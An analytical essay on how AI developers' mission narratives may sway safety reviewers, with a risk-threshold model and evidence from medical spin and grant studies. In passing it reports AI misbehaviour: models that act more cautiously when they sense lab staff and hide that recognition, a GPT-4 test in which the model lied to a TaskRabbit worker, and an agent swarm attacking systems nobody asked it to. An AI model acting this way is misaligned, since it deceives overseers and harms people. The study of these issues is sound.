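# How developers' mission narratives shape the judgments of AI safety reviewers

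## Who reviews AI systems, and what developers tell them

People examine powerful AI models for danger before companies release them and, increasingly, during training. They check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, whether it might work against its operators, and whether the company's safeguards would hold. A reviewer is anyone who judges a developer's system or safety practices and is expected to do so independently, whether the developer, a funder or a government pays for the work.

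Developers give reviewers evidence about a system, along with the same mission narrative they give everyone else, which explains why the work matters, why it cannot wait and why this particular company should do it. The narrative may be sincere and even true. The worry is that it can change a safety judgment without any change in the evidence. For example, two reviewers might read the same test results, and one might approve the release because she believes the company is about to cure cancer.

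### The reviewers

Safety teams at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and their competitors test their companies' models during training and before release. Much of what they learn goes into a risk report, a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. These in-house reviewers have the best access to the models but the least independence from the developer, and many of them chose their employer partly for its mission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has recruited thousands of people and that many came because of its reputation for acting responsibly in some ways.

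A few outside research organisations evaluate models from several developers. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete without help, and also investigates incidents. Apollo Research, in London, looks for deception, such as a model behaving well only when it detects a test. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, studies how models behave and why. These groups publish evaluation reports, and developers often publish summaries of the findings alongside their own. Governments also have testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have examined unreleased models under agreements with the developers.

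Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their use of third-party evaluators amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026). California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, CalMatters reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

The newest kind of reviewer is still mostly at the planning stage. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims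 their developers intended. An internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure problems get fixed. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

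None of this is law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the audited firms will help set standards that their auditors may use.

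### Where a review turns on judgment

Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Reviewers therefore have to work out for themselves what to test, what to ask for and what the results mean, whereas a financial auditor can check a company's books against accounting rules that somebody else wrote.

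A model may do well on a test because it is safe or because it adjusts to its audience, and a reviewer cannot always tell which from the transcript. In August 2026, Transluce's researchers gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned longer and more critically. Older models sometimes wrote in their visible reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley computer scientist who leads Transluce.

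Specialists disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that reviewers need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not expect to be observed. Steinhardt doubts that sampling random interactions would let anyone anticipate new problems. Chiodo also thinks that documents alone are close to useless, since an auditor with a million of them gets no more done than one with none, and says that auditors need access to people. He is probably right about access, but the staff who can explain a system are also the people most likely to believe in the company's mission, and critics already warn that evaluators who sit among employees will absorb the company's outlook.

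Reviewers also have to judge how much remaining danger is acceptable, given what the model might do for people. No measurement can settle this, so their view of the developer's purpose can influence this judgment more than any other.

### Uniqueness, urgency and importance

Mission narratives differ between companies, but three claims recur: the technology or its developer is unlike any other, time is short, and the future of civilisation depends on the outcome.

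OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes a claim of the first kind, uniqueness. The company is working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It argues that it must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." Amodei makes a related case for Anthropic. He argues that a company that builds carefully, publishes its safety methods and attracts the best recruits will push its competitors to copy it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and concludes that the world can face less risk from AI with such a company than without it. The argument may be correct, but no test of a model can confirm or refute it, because it compares the actual world with one in which Anthropic does not exist.

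Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is the plainest statement of urgency. "I feel the urgency personally," he writes, explaining that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, more people would die for every month of delay.

The same essay also expresses an urgency that points the other way. Amodei writes that progress has sped up drastically since the summer of 2026 because AI systems now do a growing part of the work of building their successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. He also describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident injured no one and did very little economic damage,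 but Amodei fears that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Given the same logs, a reviewer who shares that forecast will treat the incident as a near miss, while one who doesn't may record it as a minor fault.

Amodei concludes that developers should slow down. He proposes common limits on the pace of progress and commits Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer's offices or systems for weeks or months. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Not every mission narrative, then, is a plea for quick approval. But this one still claims a special role for the developer. Amodei calls a halt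 to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first.

Claims of civilisational importance are the easiest to find. OpenAI writes in its Charter that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," a fiduciary duty being a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, made a larger claim in a post on X, where he described "propagating super intelligence to the stars" as a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system). The post is quoted here from *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* by Torres (2026), a hostile reader who takes it as a sign that Musk now accepts humanity's replacement. It is one executive's remark, not company policy, and Musk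 did not address it to reviewers.

Companies also revise these texts. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit. OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, with a typical trigger being "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement by OpenAI's chief executive, keeps the mission of benefiting all of humanity but has no such promise. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts before it proceeds. The Charter's wording is more useful to a reviewer, because an outsider can check whether a company kept a promise with a stated trigger but can hardly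 check whether it fulfilled a duty to humanity.

### The opposite reading

Critics regard the same language as marketing. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led the effort, and the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They say that the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes a disconnect between the company's branding and its conduct.

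Others had already made parts of this case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race, with a stock offering ahead and talk of a $30 trillion market. He asks why the industry should get to regulate itself at all. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the statement, addresses the moral argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He says he does not know whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than your competitors, but he is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to force the choice.

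The two camps mainly dispute whether Amodei means what he writes, but this matters less to a reviewer because his sincerity doesn't settle whether a given model can help make a pathogen. The critics' statement concerns Anthropic's conduct and contains no test results, so a reviewer who marked a model down because of it would be making the same mistake as one who marked it up because of the company's mission. A company's record of weakened pledges does bear on how far to trust its future promises. The signatories name investors, employees and the public as the audience for the branding. They do not mention outside reviewers, though a company's own safety staff are employees.

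### What studies of industry influence measure

Researchers have begun to catalogue how AI companies influence the people who write rules for them. The usual term is regulatory capture, meaning that an industry bends regulation towards its own interests at the public's expense.

The larger catalogue comes from a team centred on Trinity College Dublin. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) set out a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying to the hiring of former officials. They went through 100 news articles by hand, using 25 to validate the taxonomy and 75 from Reuters to see how often each mechanism appeared. They counted 249 instances. The two most frequent categories were influence over discourse and knowledge, which includes the framing of narratives, and the evasion or contentious interpretation of existing law. The most common justifications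 they recorded alongside these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

Only the last of these closely resembles a mission narrative, since it overlaps with the argument that a democracy must build powerful AI before its rivals. The other two are complaints about the cost of rules, which any industry might make. The numbers also come from press coverage, so tactics that reporters rarely see will rarely be counted. Birhane and colleagues call their work descriptive and do not try to measure how much capture occurs or determine what causes it.

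For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts were American, and they came from government, universities and civil society. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most at the time.

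| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the channel closest to a mission narrative, because a developer that persuades officials that certain questions matter has shaped the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Most of the experts nevertheless did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. They worried about how much influence industry had and what it could lead to, mainly weak rules or none. The sample is small, the table may have prompted some answers, and the interviews took place more than two years before the White House Accord. One detail of the framework still applies to auditors, because Wei and colleagues list private regulators, alongside academics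 and the media, among the intermediaries through which a company can influence policy without approaching an official.

Birhane and colleagues coded newspaper articles, and Wei and colleagues collected expert opinion about policymaking, so neither study measured a safety judgment. A direct test would resemble Transluce's experiment with the roles reversed. Researchers would give two groups of qualified reviewers the same risk report and test results, add the developer's mission narrative for one group only, and compare the verdicts. Since nothing else varied, a difference would show that the narrative had affected the reviewers' judgment.

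Without such results, the case that mission narratives sway AI safety reviewers rests on evidence from other fields: drug approval panels, peer review, research on conflicts of interest, and bank supervision. People in those fields also judge technical evidence from an interested party, often under time pressure. The comparison is imperfect. A drug panel usually has controlled trials to assess, and a bank examiner has capital rules to apply, so both have more solid evidence or rules to rely on than an AI reviewer does. A good story may therefore sway AI reviewers more, but this too is a guess until someone runs the test.

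## How claims of uniqueness, urgency and importance enter a safety judgment

A reviewer who approves or refuses a release weighs a possible harm against a benefit, even if she never puts a number on either. Numbers make it easier to see where a mission narrative comes in. Let p be the probability that the release causes serious harm, H the size of the harm that the release would add, and B the benefit of releasing now instead of after more review, in the same units as H. Releasing now gains B and costs p × H on average, so it is worthwhile only if

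p < B/H

The ratio B/H is the reviewer's approval threshold, the highest probability of serious harm at which she would still accept release. If the harm would be 200 times as large as the benefit of not waiting, her threshold is 1/200, or 0.5%.

Doctors have long had a rule of this kind. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two cut-off probabilities for a doctor who suspects a disease. She should withhold treatment below the lower one, test first between the two, and treat at once above the higher one. A test is worth doing only if the result could change her decision. By the same logic, a mission narrative matters most in borderline cases, since a reviewer who puts p at 20% will refuse under almost any account of the benefits.

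The simple rule ignores the possibility that a serious accident would also wipe out the benefit. Accounting for this would change the threshold only slightly, to B/(B + H), or 1/201 here. The rule's assumption that further review would catch the danger matters more. If review had only an even chance of catching it, waiting would prevent only half of the expected harm, and the threshold would double to 1%. A reviewer who comes to believe that more testing is pointless will therefore accept more risk, sometimes correctly.

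### Four routes to a different verdict

Suppose a reviewer reads a developer's risk report and test results and estimates p at 1.5%. The table shows what happens as she accepts parts of the developer's story. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the reviewer believes | B | H | Approval threshold | Verdict at p = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her starting view | 1 | 200 | 0.5% | Refuse |
| Delay costs twice as much as she thought | 2 | 200 | 1% | Refuse |
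| Delay costs twice as much, and half of the harm would happen anyway | 2 | 100 | 2% | Accept |

She has learned nothing new about the model and still thinks it has a 1.5% chance of causing serious harm. Only B and H have changed. Claims of urgency raise B. The claim that a less careful rival would release a similar model anyway lowers H, because H counts only the harm that this release adds.

A narrative can also lower p itself, through trust. The reviewer assumes that people who worry so much about catastrophe would have noticed a problem. This is a halo effect: a good impression of one quality (here, good intentions) raises the rating of another (safety). The effect can have more influence when hard measurements run out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's newest model had reached the ceiling of most of the company's tests of autonomous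 work. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about the model's abilities, and so about the risk, mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Those 16 people may well have been right, but an outsider who relies on their answers is relying partly on her opinion of them.

The narrative can change a reviewer's decision through shifts that are each small enough to pass for ordinary judgment. If it lowers p by a third, to 1%, raises B by half, to 1.5, and lowers H by a third, to 133, the threshold rises to about 1.1%, which is above p, so the reviewer accepts.

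Finally, these claims can affect how hard a reviewer looks. She may test less thoroughly if she trusts the developer or feels that time is short. Say she starts with a 2% estimate that a model is dangerous, and a thorough test would expose a dangerous model 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result should lower her estimate to about 0.4%, which is below her threshold for refusing approval. A hurried version that exposes only 30% of dangerous models should lower it to only about 1.4%, which is above the threshold. If she treats the hurried test as a thorough one, she will approve a model that she ought to refuse. Of the ways these claims can affect her judgment, this is the hardest for others to detect, because her report will contain the same clean result and reasoning as if she had tested thoroughly.

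Nobody can check a reviewer's estimate of harm against an established value. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to quantify the harm that a model adds. They multiply the number of attacks per year by the chance that each one succeeds and by the damage per success, then subtract the same product for a world without the AI. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Reported losses in the FBI's 2024 figures were $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. When estimates of the harm already happening differ by a factor of ten, a reviewer can halve H, her estimate of the harm, without seeming unreasonable to her colleagues.

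### When urgency is a good reason

Delaying a release can do harm. Drug regulators accept more risk for patients who have no other treatment, and an AI reviewer may do the same if a release would do something useful now that nothing else can. For example, software companies might need a model to find and fix security holes before attackers get a similar one. The reviewer should then ask how much of the benefit depends on this model and how long the review would delay that benefit.

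Mission narratives tend to lead reviewers to use a much larger figure. Amodei's hope that AI will cure most major diseases is about AI as a whole. A one-month review of one model delays those cures by a month only if work on them cannot proceed without that model. A reviewer who credits the release with a year of benefits when the review would take a month multiplies B by twelve, which raises her threshold from 0.5% to 6%.

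Urgency is also a weak argument for full release if a limited release would meet the need. Anterola and colleagues scale a model's expected harm by how widely people can use it, assigning 1 to a public service, less than 1 to access for selected users, and potentially more than 1 to freely downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If limiting access to vetted users cut H to a tenth and kept half the benefit, the threshold for that limited release would be 2.5%. The reviewer who puts p at 1.5% could then approve it without accepting any of the developer's narrative.

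### The less careful rival

The argument about rivals depends on the claims that the developer is unusual in being more careful than others, and that its model is not unique because others can build one like it or soon will. Both claims can be true, but they need separate evidence. If the model were unique, rivals would have no equivalent to release.

Anthropic has made an argument about competition part of its safety rules. The company used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why it dropped that promise. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer,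 told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," as quoted by PC Gamer. Yet Anthropic also writes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen."

A reviewer can legitimately compare a model with a rival system if that system exists and the reviewer has measured it. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that only reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities adds minimal risk, but most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers also choose different baselines. A model might add a great deal of risk compared with a world without AI but very little compared with a competitor's model from last month, so the choice of baseline largely determines H.

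The argument is much weaker when the rival's release is only a forecast, because rivals sometimes wait. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said at the same time that it had no plans to release its stronger internal model, although it may have built that model only for internal work.

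A release can also make rivals more dangerous. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identifies several such effects in Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026. Competitors train their models on Claude's outputs and use Claude in their own development, Anthropic's research ideas spread, and its success attracts investment to the whole field. Mowshowitz adds that competitors push harder when they fall behind. A reviewer who subtracts the harm that rivals would cause anyway should add back any part of it that the release helps cause.

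This reasoning creates a further problem when every developer uses it. Three developers might have equally dangerous models, each of which could cause a harm of 200. Each developer argues that the other two will release regardless, so its own release adds almost nothing. If each developer's reviewer accepts this argument, the full harm of 200 becomes possible, even though each reviewer approved a release that seemed to add little to it.

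Anthropic has put some limits on how it uses the argument. It has committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals pose it too. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help govern the company. And if Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone is about to have a model capable of automating AI research, it commits to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A reviewer can use that last commitment to ask for the evidence about who is ahead before she hears about less careful competitors.

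### Uniqueness and the missing past cases

People usually estimate the chance of a failure from how often similar things have failed before. If AI is unlike any earlier technology, the records of drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants seem not to apply, and if the developer is unlike its competitors, their accidents seem not to apply either. A reviewer who accepts both claims can check the developer's assurances only against its other assurances.

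Some differences matter. Unlike a chemical, a model may be able to recognise that someone is testing it. A developer may be the only one with a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. In both cases the reviewer can name the difference, say whether it makes harm more or less likely, and look for a way to test it. Novelty alone is no reason to lower p, but with fewer past cases she should be less sure of her estimate in both directions.

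A reviewer can nearly always find some relevant history, even if it is only the developer's own. Mowshowitz quotes an example from Anthropic's August report. During training, software grades a model's answers. The grader is not supposed to see the model's private reasoning, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write what looks good. Anthropic found that some of this reasoning had leaked into the grading of several models, including in 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. More than once, the company had believed that it had removed almost all the leaks, "only to discover additional sources." Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this. A reviewer who is told that a similar fault is now fixed can weigh the claim against this record, however unusual the company may be.

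### Importance raises both sides

If AI is as important as its developers believe, both the benefits of success (B) and the damage from failure (H) are larger. If both grow tenfold, their ratio stays at 1/200 and the threshold does not move. Importance favours release only if the reviewer applies it to the benefits but not the harms. If some of the harms are permanent, such as human extinction, H may grow faster than B, in which case the threshold should fall.

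Importance does give a good reason to spend more on the review. At B = 1, H = 200 and p = 1.5%, approving the release loses 2 units on average (3 of expected harm, less 1 of benefit). If greater importance makes both the benefit and the harm ten times as large, the same mistake loses 20, but a month of testing needs no more staff or computers than before. Developers sometimes conclude themselves that the importance of AI calls for caution. OpenAI cites its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution," and the company says it will advocate for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

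Anthropic's policy also allows the company to count its mission directly as a benefit. Every risk report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. When the company relies on a comparison with rivals in a dangerous industry, it must discuss the benefits of keeping its models or advancing the frontier, "including considerations related to our mission." According to Mowshowitz's summary, the August report lists benefits of Anthropic's position that include its support for some safety laws, its refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses, and its publication of safety information. Anthropic concluded that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz writes, "They would think that," and says the company obviously cannot be objective about it, though he sees both sides of the argument.

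A company can fairly count benefits such as its support for a safety law when it decides whether to exist, but they are less useful for judging a particular model. That support is worth the same whether the next model is harmless or can design a virus, so it raises the benefit, B, by the same amount for both. A reviewer who includes it should at least ask how much of that benefit the company would lose by releasing the model a month later, which will often be almost none.

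### When the story is about danger

Mission narratives also contain warnings, which can lead reviewers to overrate what a system can do. Someone who expects a model to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims covertly, may see intention in an odd transcript that a more neutral reader would attribute to a confusing prompt. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a report in which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found weaknesses of this kind in the field's own methods. They wrote that many tests for scheming "hinge on anecdotal evidence" and lack hypotheses and control conditions. A control condition might be the same task without the pressure that supposedly provokes the scheming, which would let the tester tell whether the pressure had any effect.

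A well-known story from 2023 shows how this happens. In a safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and falsely denied being one. People who retold the story often left out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model, which could not do so itself. The test still showed that the model could produce a convincing lie, but not that it could plan and carry out the scheme alone, which is what a reviewer would most want to know.

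Overrating danger can lead a reviewer to refuse a release that is worth making. If the true p is 0.3%, a release with B = 1 and H = 200 has an average gain of 0.4, but a reviewer whom frightening stories have persuaded to put p at 0.9% will refuse it. Such stories can also favor release. A model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, so the reviewer may expect more benefit from it. She may think better of a developer that warns about its own product, and trust its safeguards more. She may also conclude that it is better for such a model to come from this company than from a worse one. The same warning can thus raise p and B while lowering H, and its net effect depends on which change is largest. Experiments on framing in other fields give some idea of how easily expert judgments shift, but they don't establish whether such warnings make approval more or less likely for AI.

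### Who has to prove what

So far the reviewer has had a single estimate of p, but in practice she may be able to say only that it lies between 0.1% and 3%. If the threshold is 0.5%, the decision then depends on the default. The model is released if the rule is to release unless someone shows that p is above the threshold, and held if the rule is to hold unless someone shows that p is below it.

Some critics of AI evaluation argue that evaluators place the burden of proof on the wrong party. Leading AI scientists have warned that the technology could cause human extinction, and experts disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. While that disagreement lasts, the critics argue, companies should have to prove that their work will not kill everyone before they continue. By the critics' account, evaluators instead let development go on until an outsider shows that a particular system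 is dangerous. The public, through charities and government agencies, then takes on the companies' burden of proof, and the companies can point to the tests as a sign of responsibility.

The limits of testing make this objection stronger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. A tester can show that a model can do something, but if she fails, she may simply not have found the right prompt or tools. So if release is the default, weak tests help the developer, because a test that finds nothing leaves the default in place.

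Safety evaluation does not have to place the burden of proof on reviewers, and some recent reviews place it on the developer. In May 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report (METR 2026). Anthropic had to argue that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, and METR judged that argument without first having to find a dangerous model. Outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) went further in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They recommended that the organisation releasing a model write the safety case itself, since it takes responsibility for the release, and state which changes to the model would invalidate the argument.

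Companies have also taken precautions against dangers they had not proved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that further tests would show the model had crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI took a similar "precautionary approach" with ChatGPT Agent. Defenders of evaluation add that a law can put the burden of proof on developers only if someone already knows how to judge the proof, and that today's voluntary testing therefore lays the groundwork for regulation.

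This answers the charge that evaluation must favour the developer, but it does not fully answer the complaint about who decides. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old rules required particular safeguards at fixed capability levels, and that the company had committed to pause if it lacked them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the new arrangement relies on "reasonable-to-us arguments" that the benefits exceed the risks. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision, and an outside reviewer may publish her disagreement but cannot stop the release.

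If a developer must remove all doubt, as the critics' standard requires, the approval threshold is effectively zero and no test or argument could meet it. That is a case for halting development. Some of the critics openly want this, and better evaluation would not satisfy them. A less absolute standard would require the developer to show that p is below a stated threshold, and would treat an inconclusive review as a refusal. The reviewer would still have to choose B and H, so a mission narrative could still affect the result, but the developer could no longer benefit from an inconclusive test.

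## How promotional language and prestige move expert judges

Nobody has yet run an experiment on whether mission narratives sway AI safety reviewers, but researchers in other fields have run similar ones. They changed only the wording of a medical report, the name on an economics paper or the charitable record of a winery, then compared people's ratings. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern in the records of grant agencies and prosecutors. Those records contain real decisions by professionals, but many things vary at once, so a correlation is weaker evidence that the wording or reputation affected the decisions.

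### Optimistic wording in medical reports

Medical researchers use the word spin for reporting that makes a treatment look better than its trial results support. For example, a trial finds no statistically significant benefit on its main measure, but its authors call the result "encouraging" or describe a "trend toward improvement." *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. In 20 of those 25, the spin was optimistic language.

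The best test of how spin affects experts is a randomised trial called SPIIN. The Paris epidemiologist Isabelle Boutron and her colleagues collected abstracts, the summaries at the head of papers, from cancer trials that had found no significant benefit on their main measure. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract either with spin or without it. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes the clinicians as trial investigators, reviewers and people who had written trial reports, mostly from Europe and North America.

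The systematic review *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (2017) reports that clinicians who read spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The same readers rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous and were keener to read the full paper. They apparently noticed a problem with the trial and still thought better of the treatment. An AI safety reviewer who recognises that a risk report is promotional may therefore still be swayed by it.

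But the clinicians had only an abstract, while an AI reviewer usually has a long report and sometimes the model itself, and so has more chances to correct a first impression. The clinicians' ratings also didn't commit them to any decision. Spin did not measurably change how important they thought the study was or whether they wanted another trial. A shift of 0.71 points out of ten would change a verdict only in a close case.

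Few researchers have repeated the test. Of the 35 reports on spin that the 2017 review covered, two examined its effect on readers. One was SPIIN, and the other compared journal articles about antidepressants for anxiety with the FDA's reviews of the same trials. The articles on three of the 16 trials without a positive result contained spin, and the FDA had judged all three trials to be questionable or negative. This is mildly reassuring about regulators, but the comparison can't show how FDA staff would have reacted to the spin, because they analyse the company's data themselves and don't depend on a journal's summary. An AI reviewer who works only from the developer's write-up is more like the clinicians in SPIIN.

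Spin seems to sway lay readers more than clinicians. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) gave patients and caregivers news stories about drug studies, with or without spin, and asked how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. When the study was preclinical, meaning that nobody had yet tried the drug on people, the average answer was 7.5 out of 10 with spin and 5.8 without. For early trials in people, it was 7.6 with spin and 5.8 without. These gaps are more than twice the one among clinicians, but the texts and questions differed, so the comparison doesn't measure how much expertise protects readers.

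A single official word may be enough to sway readers. In a 2015 trial, Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues found that lay readers thought better of a new drug, and of the evidence for it, when its description included "breakthrough," a label the FDA gives to drugs with promising early results. Findings about lay readers carry over poorly to specialists who test models, but better to members of a company's board committee or a government panel, who may have to act on a safety report without being able to check it.

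### Promotional words in grant applications

Grant reviewers, like AI safety reviewers but unlike clinicians, judge a promise about the future, largely on the applicant's own account of it. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 139 promotional words appeared in applications to three funders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark supplied 13,520 applications from 2015 to 2022, of which it had funded about one in six. Staff at one American university had sent the other 3,210 to the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation.

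Some words on the list, including "unique," "unprecedented," "revolutionary," "urgent," "vital" and "paramount," could have come from a mission narrative. Others, such as "reproducible," "interdisciplinary" and "international," may just describe a project accurately.

The typical application contained about one promotional word per hundred. Peng and colleagues controlled for the applicant's publications, citations, earlier grants, age and gender, and for the text's length and readability. In the Danish data, each additional promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, which would move an applicant with an 11% chance to roughly 15%. The near doubling that the researchers emphasise, from 11% to 21%, requires about two additional words per hundred, the difference between an application with none and one with twice the usual number. The American applications showed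 much the same pattern.

None of this evidence comes from an experiment, so the pattern may arise because applicants with better ideas describe them more enthusiastically. In that case, promotional words would give reviewers accurate information. Peng and colleagues lean towards this view. They measured each Danish proposal's novelty by how unusual its mix of cited work was, and proposals with more promotional words scored higher. Funded projects whose proposals used more promotional words also later led to papers in journals with higher average citations.

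Their other results make the innocent explanation less convincing. The novelty score did not predict which proposals the foundation funded, so the words are unlikely to have helped applicants by drawing reviewers' attention to that kind of novelty. The journal result is also ambiguous, because scientists who write promotional applications probably write promotional papers, and journal editors may respond to the same words as grant reviewers. The words may also reflect some quality that neither measure captures, and the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

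The researchers replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, such as "specific" for "unique," and had a language model score how positive each sentence sounded. When they replaced every promotional word, the score fell for about nine in ten of the American applications. But no grant reviewer read the altered versions, so the result shows only that promotional words sound positive. When the researchers predicted funding from both overall tone and the share of promotional words, tone no longer helped. This casts some doubt on the idea that the words work by making a proposal sound positive.

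Giving the original and altered versions to real reviewers would be a much better test. It would suit AI risk reports well, because a researcher could remove a report's promotional words without changing its measurements. The effect of those words might be smaller than in grant applications, where everyone expects applicants to sell their ideas, or larger, because readers who expect a sober technical document may be less on guard.

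### The same paper under different names

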